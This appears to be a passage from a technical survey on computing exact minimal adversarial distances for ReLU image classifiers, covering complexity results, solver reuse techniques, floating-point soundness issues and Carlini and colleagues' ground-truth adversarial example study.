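The L0 distance is the number of inputs that change, however far each one moves. In the two-input network ε* is 1 in L0, because changing x1 alone is enough. The distance is always a whole number, so a few decision queries can find it, but each query has to cover every possible choice of pixels. For five pixels out of 784 there are about 2.4 × 10^12 choices. A mixed-integer program can represent the choice by adding 784 yes-or-no variables, one per pixel. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead runs branch and bound over sets of pixels. Each case consists of a set of pixels and a limit on how many changed pixels may lie outside it. To bound a case, FocusBranch traces linear bounds on the scores back to the pixels, much as FastLin does, and adds up the largest contributions that the case allows. If the bound is inconclusive, it either adds a pixel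 to the set and lowers the limit, or covers the set with smaller, overlapping ones. If a case is down to one specific choice of pixels and still undecided, FocusBranch passes it to a mixed-integer program. With 30 minutes per problem, it proved that no change to five pixels could alter the decision in 641 of 740 problems, against 375 for the strongest earlier tool. The 740 problems exclude images for which an attack had already found an adversarial example with that many pixels. Six pixels were harder, and FocusBranch proved between 8.5% and 89% of problems, depending on the network.

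### Which norms the verifiers accept

Tsay and colleagues note that verification problems typically use L∞. Any verifier that accepts a range for each input can handle it. Of the exact tools covered so far, MIPVerify accepts L∞, L1 and L2. Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert in L∞ and L2, and the argument that its search is correct also holds for L1. Reluplex was built for L∞, and according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* it can't easily be extended beyond L1. FocusBranch handles only L0.

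A verifier that accepts only a range for each input and linear conditions on the outputs can still answer L1 queries. The user adds an output to the network that computes the L1 distance from the original input, using the identity |t| = ReLU(2t) − t for each pixel. The user then searches for an input within the ranges for which another class scores highest and the new output is at most r. This adds up to one ReLU per pixel, the same number that Carlini and colleagues added. No such output can compute the exact L2 distance, because ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions and squaring is not piecewise linear.

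## What the computation costs and how solvers reuse work

No known method computes ε* quickly for every ReLU network, whichever norm measures the distance, and complexity theory gives good reason to think that none exists. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

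### Hardness in the worst case

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier assigns a different class to some point within L∞ distance ε of a given input. Their result also holds for targeted queries and for every other Lp distance, including L1 and L2.

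The theorem assumes that inputs have finite precision, meaning that every input takes up the same limited number of bits and any two different inputs lie at least some fixed distance apart. Ordinary image files and 32-bit numbers satisfy this, but the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 doesn't. This assumption guarantees that a proposed adversarial example is short enough to check by running the network once. No comparably short check is known for confirming that no adversarial example exists, which helps explain why an UNSAT answer is harder to audit than a SAT answer.

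Computing ε* is at least as hard as answering a decision query, because once ε* is known, comparing it with the query's radius gives the answer.

Approximating ε* is hard too, at least in L1. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(n^c) can give this guarantee.

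The proof converts a known hard problem, set cover, into a network. Suppose a region has several possible sites for ambulance stations, each within reach of certain towns, and the task is to serve every town with as few stations as possible. The network has these parts:

1. Each of the d sites gets one input u between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.
2. Two ReLUs per site compute t = ReLU(u − (1 − 1/d)) − ReLU(1/d − u). This is positive only if u exceeds 1 − 1/d.
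3. Each town gets the largest t among the sites that can reach it.
4. The output is the smallest of the town values, and the class changes when the output rises above 0.

ReLUs can compute the largest and smallest values in steps 3 and 4, using the identity for the maximum from the previous section. Suppose the first of three sites reaches towns 1 and 2, the second reaches towns 2 and 3, and the third reaches towns 3 and 4. Only the first site reaches town 1 and only the third reaches town 4, so the inputs for those two sites must both exceed 2/3. Together the two sites also serve towns 2 and 3. The smallest number of stations is therefore two, and the L1 distance ε* is 2/3 times that number, or 4/3.

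In general, ε* equals (1 − 1/d) times the smallest number of stations. An algorithm that approximates ε* would therefore approximate the smallest number of stations equally well, and complexity theorists had already proved that approximating that number within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n is hard, where n is the number of towns. In the theorem, n is the number of ReLUs, but the network in the proof has more ReLUs than towns. As long as the number of sites is at most a fixed power of the number of towns, this changes the logarithm by only a constant factor, so the unavoidable error still grows with the size of the network.

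These results concern the worst case, including networks that encode problems such as placing ambulance stations, which classifiers aren't trained to solve. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their proof doesn't account for how likely its networks are to arise. The theorems also don't identify the trained networks for which the exact distance is hard to compute. On two small trained digit classifiers, the fast lower bounds in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* were about 2.5 and 3 times smaller than the exact L∞ distances.

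### Why queries near ε* cost the most

In the two-input network, the difficulty of a query changes with its radius. Suppose a verifier answers an L∞ query by finding the largest score B in the box of radius r. It tries interval bounds first, then a linear program with both ReLUs relaxed to triangles, and then splits.

| Radius | Answer | What settles the query |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | UNSAT | both ReLUs are off everywhere, so score B is 0 |
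| 0.25 to 0.571 | UNSAT | interval bounds |
| 0.571 to 0.7 | UNSAT | one linear program |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | UNSAT | the linear program and one split |
| 0.75 to 1 | SAT | the linear program and one split |
| 1 and above | SAT | the first linear program |

For radii above 0.5, the relaxed maximum is 2.5r − 0.75, at the corner (−r, r). It reaches 1 at r = 0.7, while the true maximum, 2r − 0.5, reaches 1 at r = 0.75. Between those radii the network is safe but the relaxation can't prove it, so the verifier has to split.

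At radii just above 0.75, an adversarial example exists, but the linear program's solution is at the wrong corner. At radius 0.8, for example, it returns (−0.8, 0.8), where the real score B is only 0.7, and the verifier must split on h1 to find the adversarial example (0.8, 0.8). From radius 1 upward, the corner (−r, r) is in class B, so the first linear program finds an adversarial example without a split.

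The rise is much steeper in larger networks because many more ReLUs become unstable as the radius grows. Well past ε*, an attack often finds an adversarial example before the verifier has to search.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested three fully connected digit classifiers on up to ten images. For each image, they queried 20 L∞ radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then moved in steps of 0.002 from both sides towards the point where the answer changed from UNSAT to SAT, until a query took longer than an hour. Of 798 queries, 474 timed out, many of them near that change. This share is higher than evenly spaced radii would give, because the procedure places extra queries there.

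This is a particular problem for bisection, because each extra decimal digit of precision adds three or four queries, and these may be the hardest in the search.

### Unstable ReLUs matter more than total size

Tjeng and colleagues measured how long MIPVerify took to answer decision queries on digit classifiers at an L∞ radius of 0.1. They trained some networks on adversarial examples and others with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss within the ball. The table gives averages per image.

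| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival classes ruled out early | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500, certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

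The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the adversarially trained one took 39 times as long as the other. It had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs, and the verifier could rule out fewer rival classes before the search.

The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain solve time, since the slowest network had fewer than the second slowest. On the slowest network, the verifier couldn't rule out any rival classes in advance, so every query had to consider all nine. Its average time is also an underestimate, because Tjeng and colleagues limited each query to 1,200 seconds, which left about 16% of this network's images undecided.

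Even the number of unstable ReLUs suggests a larger search than the solver needs. With 121 of them, the small certified network could have up to 2^121 activation patterns in the ball, about 2.7 × 10^36, but the solver explored an average of 1.9 nodes. Tight bounds settled most queries at the root, just as a single linear program settled every radius from 0.571 to 0.7 in the two-input network.

Verification takes less computing time when more ReLUs are stable, so one can train a network to have more stable ReLUs. Marro and Lombardi included networks trained with a penalty on unstable ReLUs and then pruned by setting some weights to zero. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, these networks classified 32% to 37% of images correctly, compared with 45% to 51% for networks trained only on adversarial examples. Much of the saving in computing time can therefore require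 accepting a less accurate classifier.

### How far the timings can be compared

In Tjeng and colleagues' comparison, MIPVerify found ε* 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They ran MIPVerify on an eight-core machine but took the Reluplex times from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, where they were measured on a single core. Eight cores can't account for a hundredfold difference, so most of the gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

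The comparison covers only two small digit classifiers. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of minimising the distance directly instead of bisecting, because the two tools differ in almost every other respect, including how they relax ReLUs and choose splits. When Strong and colleagues ran both approaches with the same verifier, neither did better on every set of problems.

### Reusing combinations that a verifier has ruled out

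Elsaleh and colleagues reduce the repeated work in a bisection by saving conflicts from one query to the next. A conflict is a combination of ReLU states that the verifier has proved no adversarial example in the ball can produce.

In the two-input network, "h1 off" is a conflict at radius 0.9. With h1 off, score B equals h2, which is at most 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.85. The ball contains inputs with h1 off, but none of them is in class B.

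A conflict proved at one radius also holds at every smaller radius. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose a combination of ReLU states is a conflict at radius R, and let r be smaller than R.
2. Suppose, for contradiction, that some adversarial example within radius r has that combination.
3. The same input also lies within radius R. The network hasn't changed, so the input has the same ReLU states and the same class there.
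4. It is therefore an adversarial example within radius R that has the combination, which contradicts step 1.

The argument fails in the other direction, because the larger ball contains inputs that the smaller one doesn't. At radius 1, the point (−1, 0) is adversarial and has h1 off, so the conflict from radius 0.9 no longer holds.

Elsaleh and colleagues built this into Marabou. At each node, Marabou first calculates bounds, then a SAT solver compares the ReLU states fixed so far with the list of conflicts. If the states contain a conflict, the verifier discards the node. If they contain all but one of a conflict's states, the remaining ReLU must be in the opposite of its state in the conflict, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

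In the bisection on the two-input network, the query at 0.7875 returned SAT and the next query was at 0.73125. If the verifier examined "h1 off" first at 0.7875, it recorded a conflict before finding the adversarial example. At 0.73125 it can then assume that h1 is on, and a single linear program gives a maximum score B of 0.9625, which proves UNSAT. Without the conflict it needs three linear programs. If it had examined "h1 on" first at 0.7875, it would have found the example immediately and stopped without recording a conflict.

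Later queries in a bisection can reuse all the conflicts found by a SAT query, because every remaining radius is smaller. After an UNSAT query, every remaining radius is larger, so its conflicts can't be reused, even though UNSAT queries examine every case and so produce the most complete lists. Conflicts from a query that times out can also be reused if the search later tries a smaller radius.

This probably explains why the measured gain was modest. Elsaleh and colleagues computed L∞ distances to a precision of 0.001 for 1,000 images of digits, on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs.

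| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Images solved before the timeout | 160 | 185 |
| Average time per image (s) | 315.6 | 233.5 |

The verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but conflicts from earlier queries closed a case or fixed a ReLU's state only about eight times. In another test, the verifier repeatedly split a region of inputs. Each piece lies inside the one it came from, so the verifier can reuse every earlier conflict. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a larger gain than in the search for ε*.

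The conflicts are also longer than necessary, because Marabou records every split on the way to a discarded node, even those the proof didn't use. A conflict that excludes "h1 off" altogether prunes more than one that excludes only "h1 off and h2 on". Shortening the conflicts would take extra computation. Elsaleh and colleagues leave this for future work, along with using conflicts to choose which ReLU to split next.

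A solver that minimises the distance directly gets much of this reuse automatically. The incumbent's distance can only shrink, so a case the solver has discarded stays discarded.

### Starting from an earlier search tree

Bosman and colleagues instead reuse work inside the mixed-integer solver through warm starting, where the solver begins each query from the previous query's search tree. This works because solving a linear program also gives a multiplier for each constraint, and the sum of the constraints weighted by these multipliers proves the bound. If only the constants in the constraints change, the same multipliers still prove a valid bound, which the solver can calculate without solving the program again.

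When h1 is on and h2 is off in the two-input network, score B is x1 + x2 − 0.5, and the box requires x1 ≤ r and x2 ≤ r. Adding these two limits, each with multiplier 1, shows that score B is at most 2r − 0.5. This bound is 0.85 at radius 0.675 and 0.9625 at radius 0.73125, so the solver can rule out the case at both radii. At radius 0.7875 the bound is 1.075, and the solver has to reopen the case.

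A solver can therefore reuse multipliers, but not conflicts, when bisection moves to a larger radius after an UNSAT answer. Neither group tested the two methods together.

The experiments used SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver that supports this kind of reuse. Bosman and colleagues took pairs of queries on the same image and network at different radii. They solved the first query, used its tree to warm-start the second, and compared the second query's solving time with and without the warm start. "Timeout" in the table means that the second query took more than an hour from scratch.

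| Network | Answers to the two queries | Pairs | From scratch (s) | Warm start (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | UNSAT, UNSAT | 968 | 538 | 16 |
| 2 layers of 256 | UNSAT, UNSAT | 648 | 730 | 83 |
| 4 layers of 256 | UNSAT, UNSAT | 164 | 503 | 21 |
| mnist-net | UNSAT, timeout | 30 | 3,600 | 877 |
| 4 layers of 256 | UNSAT, timeout | 140 | 3,600 | 341 |
| 2 layers of 256 | SAT, timeout | 21 | 3,600 | 512 |
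| 2 layers of 256 | SAT, SAT | 120 | 142 | 731 |

The three timeout rows contain only the 191 queries that warm starting solved. A total of 474 queries had timed out from scratch, so warm starting solved about 40% of them. In the last row, where both answers were SAT, warm starting was slower in 116 of 120 pairs. Most of those queries were already quick from scratch, and the solver only needed to find one adversarial example.

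Warm starting also cut average times by 82% to 96%, depending on the network, when the image changed but the radius didn't. A new image changes more than the constants in the constraints, so the old multipliers may no longer be valid, and the solver can rely only on the shape of the tree. The improvement suggests that a good order of splits for one image is often good for another. When warm starting was used from one network to another, 54 of 133 pairs got faster and 43 got slower. The average time fell by 64%, largely because some queries that had timed out became solvable. A query that reached the one-hour limit from scratch could hardly get slower, which biases the average in favour of warm starting.

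It is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a stronger verifier. Bosman and colleagues say their baseline isn't state of the art. SYMPHONY doesn't run attacks, and the program it solved used looser ReLU bounds than modern verifiers do. SYMPHONY also crashed on 67 further UNSAT pairs.

Tighter bounds pose a more basic difficulty. MIPVerify recalculates each ReLU's limits l and u for every radius. These limits are coefficients of the binary variables in the encoding, so when they change, the old multipliers may no longer give a valid proof. A verifier could keep the limits from a larger radius, which remain valid at a smaller one, but it would lose some of the tightness that keeps the search short. Bosman and colleagues tested separate pairs of queries, not a complete search for ε*, and their results don't show which choice would be faster.

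### What was in reach by 2026

The size of network a verifier can handle depends greatly on whether the user wants an answer at one radius or the exact distance. In 2018, MIPVerify timed out on only 0.31% of test images at radius 8/255 on the image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. But Tjeng and colleagues used a network trained for certification at that radius, and it misclassified 73% of the unperturbed images, which therefore needed no proof. Among the correctly classified images, about 1.1% timed out.

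The annual verification competition also scores yes-or-no answers to fixed queries, so its results show which networks a verifier can handle at a chosen radius, but not whether it could find ε* for the same images.

The networks on which solvers compute ε* itself are much smaller. In 2018, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reported that Reluplex was feasible for digit classifiers only if they had fewer than 100 ReLUs. In 2023, Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify to compute L∞ distances for about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, on nine networks per dataset with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. The solver found a provably optimal distance for 88% of the digit images and 84% of the CIFAR-10 images.

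The whole study, including the attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour per image-network pair. Marro and Lombardi chose small, shallow networks because larger ones would have taken too long, and their ordinary digit classifiers were only 90% to 96% accurate.

The network that Elsaleh and colleagues used in 2026 has 512 ReLUs and about 269,000 parameters, more than three times as many as the largest in that study. It comes from the 2021 competition's benchmarks and is tiny compared with modern image classifiers. Even with conflict reuse, Marabou found ε* to within 0.001 for only 18.5% of the images. On a network with the same layer width but four layers instead of two, SYMPHONY solved only 63 of Bosman and colleagues' 255 queries from scratch within an hour each. All 63 answers were UNSAT, so the solver established safe radii for those images but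 found no adversarial examples and gave no upper bound on ε*.

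## How exact the computed distance is

Neither bisection nor a mixed-integer solver returns ε* exactly. Bisection ends with an interval, and the solver stops once its incumbent and lower bound are nearly equal. The solver also accepts small constraint violations, and the computer running the network rounds its results. The table lists typical sizes for these errors. The three solver tolerances are the defaults of Gurobi, the commercial solver Tjeng and colleagues used for MIPVerify.

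| Source of error | Typical size | Effect on ε* = 0.75 in the two-input network |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection precision | 0.001 | an interval such as [0.7497, 0.7506] |
| Optimality gap | 0.01% of the incumbent's distance | up to 0.000075 |
| Feasibility tolerance | 0.000001 per constraint | 0.0000005 from the class condition |
| Integrality tolerance | 0.00001 per binary variable | depends on the bound u |
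| 32-bit rounding | 0.00000006 of each result | about 0.0000001 |

Carlini and colleagues stopped each bisection when the interval was 0.001 wide and reported its upper end, so the distance from a finished search can be up to 0.001 too large. Finished L∞ searches on the undefended network gave an average distance of 0.038, so the possible error is about 2.6%. In L1, where the distances were above 1 on average, the possible error is below 0.1%.

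The feasibility tolerance changes the computed distance most where the scores are nearly flat. In the two-input network, score B rises by 2 for each unit of L∞ distance near the closest point, so accepting a score of 0.999999 instead of 1 changes the computed distance by only 0.0000005. If the score rose by 0.001 per unit, the same tolerance would change the distance by 0.001.

### How a switched-off ReLU leaks

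A binary variable should equal 0 or 1, but the solver accepts any value within 0.00001 of a whole number. Since the ReLU encoding limits the output to h ≤ u·a, setting a = 0.000001 lets a ReLU that should be off output up to u/1,000,000. If u is 10,000, that output can reach 0.01, and a weight of 100 in the next layer turns 0.01 into 1.

Suppose that only h2 leaks in the two-input network, that its variable is 0.000001, and that everything else is exact.

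| Bound u on the input to h2 | Largest leak | Computed L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (the true maximum over valid inputs) | 0.0000025 | 0.74999875 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.745 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the solver returns the starting point as its own adversarial example. That answer is obviously wrong, but 0.745 looks plausible.

Tight bounds are the obvious remedy. Tjeng and colleagues introduced theirs mainly for speed, but they also report much better numerical behaviour. Very small weights can cause trouble too, because they widen the range of numbers in the program. When Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights to zero in one digit classifier, the share of timeouts fell from 16% to 3%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They note that the smaller program may also have contributed to the speedup. Pruning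 changes the network, so the distances computed for the pruned network can differ from those of the original.

Loosened constraints only admit extra points, so on their own they can lower the computed minimum but not raise it. Errors that exclude a real adversarial example are more dangerous because they can make a "proved" lower bound too high. Rounding can cause these errors inside the solver or earlier, when the verifier calculates l and u.

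### Rounding in the network itself

The definition of ε* treats the network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch and found that they usually gave different errors on the same images. When they changed a single pixel by less than a millionth, the scores fluctuated erratically even though no ReLU had switched. The deployed network therefore has no clean decision boundary at that scale, and two deployments of the same weights can have slightly different values of ε*.

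The size of the effect depends largely on the number format. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for inputs that a certifier declared safe within some L2 radius but that had a point within that radius which the executed network classified differently. The certifier was an incomplete verifier that bounds how fast the scores can change. It calculates in exact fractions, so the network's rounding was the only possible cause of these mismatches.

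| Format | Relative rounding error | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0005 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | about 10^−16 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

This error is much smaller than a bisection precision of 0.001 for a 32-bit network but can be larger for a 16-bit one. The search only shows that such failures exist at these radii, so it doesn't give an upper limit on the error.

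### Checking the two ends separately

Anyone with the network can check the upper end of the interval, U, because it comes with an adversarial example:

1. Convert the solver's point to the number format that the deployed network accepts.
2. Check that every input is still in the valid range.
3. Run the deployed network and confirm that the class has changed.
4. Calculate the distance again from the converted point, and use that as U.

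The third step often fails at first because a minimiser returns a point on the decision boundary. For the two-input network, it might return (0.7499995, 0.7499995), where score B is 0.999999 and the network still assigns class A. One fix is to require the new class to win by a small margin. If score B must reach 1.0001, the closest point becomes (0.75005, 0.75005), which is safely in class B and increases the distance by 0.00005. The margin should be used only in the search for U, because a lower bound computed with it would not rule out closer inputs that change class by less than the margin.

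The lower end, L, has no such check. It depends on the solver's proof, and therefore on the solver's arithmetic, the bounds l and u, and the assumption that the deployed network behaves as it would in exact real arithmetic.

### When verifiers and executed networks disagree

Jia and Rinard tested that assumption on MIPVerify with two small convolutional networks, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10. They used 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of each network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an input within the L∞ radius that the executed network classified differently, although MIPVerify had certified the image as robust. Only 16 of these cases involved digits. The fastest and least accurate implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

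These rates don't apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard adjusted each image's brightness until it lay almost exactly where the verifier's answer changes. The computed ε* for these images was therefore barely above the queried radius. The finding shows that a yes-or-no certificate can be wrong, but an interval of width 0.001 would probably still have contained the true distance.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, found a much larger disagreement on networks they had designed for the purpose. MIPVerify reported that no adversarial example existed anywhere in the valid range, which would make ε* infinite, although one did exist. It gave this wrong answer on the simplest version of their network in every configuration they tried, with each of Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK as the solver. No tolerance would cover this error, because it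 has no fixed size.

Agreement between solvers is therefore weak evidence when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat, but it is more reassuring for ordinary networks. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify with three solvers to find the share of test digits that have an adversarial example within 0.1. Gurobi gave an exact figure of 4.38%, the open-source solver Cbc gave a range of 4.30% to 4.82%, and GLPK gave 3.50% to 7.30%. These results are consistent, though all three solvers used the same method for calculating ReLU bounds.

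Murray also found false certificates only in manipulated networks. For three ordinary 32-bit networks, a search around every certified test image found none at the standard radii. After Murray altered the digit classifier's weights, its accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network altered the same way, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

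### Margins and sound arithmetic

The simplest way to allow for numerical error is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because the error could exceed the margin, and the manipulated networks show why they are right. For a network that the user trained, a margin of 0.001 at 32 bits seems generous given the measured errors, but this is not proven.

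A sound verifier has to bound its rounding error. It can use directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or it can solve the mixed-integer program in exact fractions. Jia and Rinard argue that using exact fractions would probably be slow, would also require calculating l and u exactly, and would give a result that applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

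Murray describes few tools that account for rounding in the network's computations. FMIPVerify does so with mixed-integer programming, but its published tests use images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Marabou and the other widely tested verifiers on Murray's list assume that both the network and the verifier compute in real arithmetic.

Murray's own certifier subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the score margin before it certifies an image. At 32 bits, this lowered the certified share from 95.74% to 95.50% on digits and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error against a 64-bit run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. At 64 bits, subtracting the bound did not lower the share, and at 16 bits the method certified no images. The certifier is incomplete, so it can't compute ε* itself.

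Verifiers can also check the network's program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) lists results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but the same configuration also gave 69 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in its basic configuration but solved only 162 problems.

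### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier records why each case of its search contains no adversarial example, so that a much simpler program can check the record. For each case, it records a list of multipliers like those that warm starting reuses. At L∞ radius 0.749, the multipliers from the warm-starting example give an upper bound of 0.998 on score B, below the 1 that class B needs. The checker only has to multiply, add, compare, and confirm that the cases cover every ReLU state.

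Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof production to Marabou and ran 180 queries on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. For the 113 that returned UNSAT, the checker examined 1.46 million final cases and rejected the recorded reason in 77. They passed those 77 to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each as UNSAT in under 20 seconds. All 113 answers were therefore right, despite a few faulty proofs.

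Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original query. The 5.7% probably understates the overhead for a full verifier, because the team had to turn off some of Marabou's faster bounding methods, for which it couldn't yet record proofs. The proofs also didn't cover Marabou's preprocessing step. A proof can be as large as the search tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unused intermediate facts and reports substantially smaller proofs for a reasonable amount of extra time.

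The checker can have flaws too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou and itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement with formal guarantees of correctness, written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover.

A search for ε* needs only one such proof, for the largest radius that returned UNSAT. Someone who found the distance with a mixed-integer solver could run a proof-producing verifier on a single query just below it, though that query may be the hardest of all. Even a perfect proof applies to the network in real arithmetic, so it rules out errors in the verifier but not rounding in the deployed network.

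### When the inputs are 8-bit images

Most image files store each pixel as a whole number k from 0 to 255, which the network receives as k/255. The verifiers covered so far search over all real values between 0 and 1, so the closest adversarial example may not correspond to any image file.

Suppose the two-input network accepted only multiples of 0.2. The closest real-valued point in L∞, (0.75, 0.75), would no longer be valid, and the minimum would rise from 0.75 to 0.8, at (0.8, 0.8). In L1 and L2 the minimum would stay at 1, because (−1, 0) would still be valid. Rounding the real-valued answer to the nearest valid point doesn't always give the correct minimum. If the inputs had to be multiples of 0.6, (0.75, 0.75) would round to (0.6, 0.6), which is in class A, and the true minimum would be 1.2.

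The 8-bit images are a subset of the real-valued inputs, so the integer minimum cannot be smaller than ε*. An UNSAT answer over the real values therefore also holds for 8-bit images, but a SAT answer may not. In L∞ the integer minimum is also a multiple of 1/255 (about 0.0039). If ε* is 0.038, which is 9.7 steps, the integer minimum is at least 10 steps, or 0.0392. It could be considerably larger if the adversarial region near the image is so thin that it contains no grid points.

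To compute the integer minimum, one can add a constraint to the mixed-integer program that 255 times each pixel is a whole number. This adds 784 integer variables for a digit image. Even with every ReLU fixed, the remaining problem is then no longer an easy convex one, because the solver may still have to branch on the pixels.

Restricting inputs to 8 bits doesn't remove the rounding problem either, since the false certificates that Murray found on the altered networks all involved pairs of 8-bit images. Rounding error disappears only if the network's own arithmetic is exact. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps that are coarse enough for rounding the result to remove any error. Binarised networks are the extreme case of this approach.

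### What to state with an "exact" distance

A reader needs the following to know what an "exact" distance means:

- the norm, the tie rule, and whether the valid inputs are real numbers or 8-bit values
- both ends of the interval, L and U, including for searches that timed out
- the solver, its version and its tolerances, and the largest bound u in the ReLU encoding
- the number format and implementation in which the adversarial example changed the class, with its distance measured after conversion to that format
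- the basis for L: the solver's answer alone, or a proof that a separate program has checked
- whether L applies to the network in real arithmetic or to the deployed one

For the two-input network, the statement could read: "Distance is measured in L∞, inputs are real numbers between −2 and 2, and ties count as B. ε* lies between 0.7497 and 0.7506. The network assigns (0.7506, 0.7506) to B in 32-bit arithmetic. A two-case proof, checked by hand, shows that the lower bound holds in real arithmetic."

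## The ground-truth adversarial examples and what attacks missed

Once a verifier has computed ε* for an image, we can measure how far an attack overshot it by the excess distance, which is the distance the attack found divided by ε*, minus 1. In the two-input network, the gradient attack that stopped at (0.75, 0.75) found an L2 distance of 1.061 where ε* is 1, so its excess distance is 6.1%.

In *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues compared the distances found by a strong attack with the exact minimal distances on a small digit classifier. They called an adversarial example "ground truth" if a verifier had proved it to be the closest one to the input. They revised the paper in 2018 and retitled it *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*.

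### Ninety searches for each network and norm

The classifier has three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs and about 20,000 weights, and it classifies 97% of test digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy on adversarial examples from an iterative attack, the method Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017.

They picked ten test images arbitrarily and tried to turn each into all nine other digits, on both networks and in both L∞ and L1. That makes 360 searches. Each began with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for an input x′ that minimises

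distance from x to x′ + c × shortfall

where the shortfall is the amount by which the best other class outscores the target, or 0 once the target wins, and c sets how much the shortfall counts. Bisection with Reluplex then narrowed the distance to within 0.001, or ran until it timed out.

In the table, the two mean distances and the first reduction cover only finished searches. The last column covers all 90 searches and uses the best distance found before the timeout for those that didn't finish.

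| Network | Norm | Finished | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Mean reduction, finished | Mean reduction, all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The percentages don't follow from the mean distances beside them. A fall from 0.042 to 0.038 is 9.5%, not 11.6%, and a fall from 6.44 to 6.36 is 1.2%, not 6.3%. Carlini and colleagues probably calculated a percentage for each search and then averaged the percentages. Suppose an attack finds distances of 1 and 10 where the exact values are 0.5 and 10. The average reduction is 25%, but the mean distance falls by only 4.5%. Both measures are valid, but the fall in mean distance gives more weight to searches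 with large distances. The two measures differ most for the six finished L1 searches on the ordinary network, 10.8% against 34.9%, and Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusions from so few.

The percentages are fractions of the attack's distance, so they understate how far that distance exceeds the exact minimum. If the exact distance is 11.6% below the attack's, the attack's is 13.1% above the exact one. The 2018 revision concludes that the attack often comes within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum, which matches the result of converting 6.2% and 11.6% in this way.

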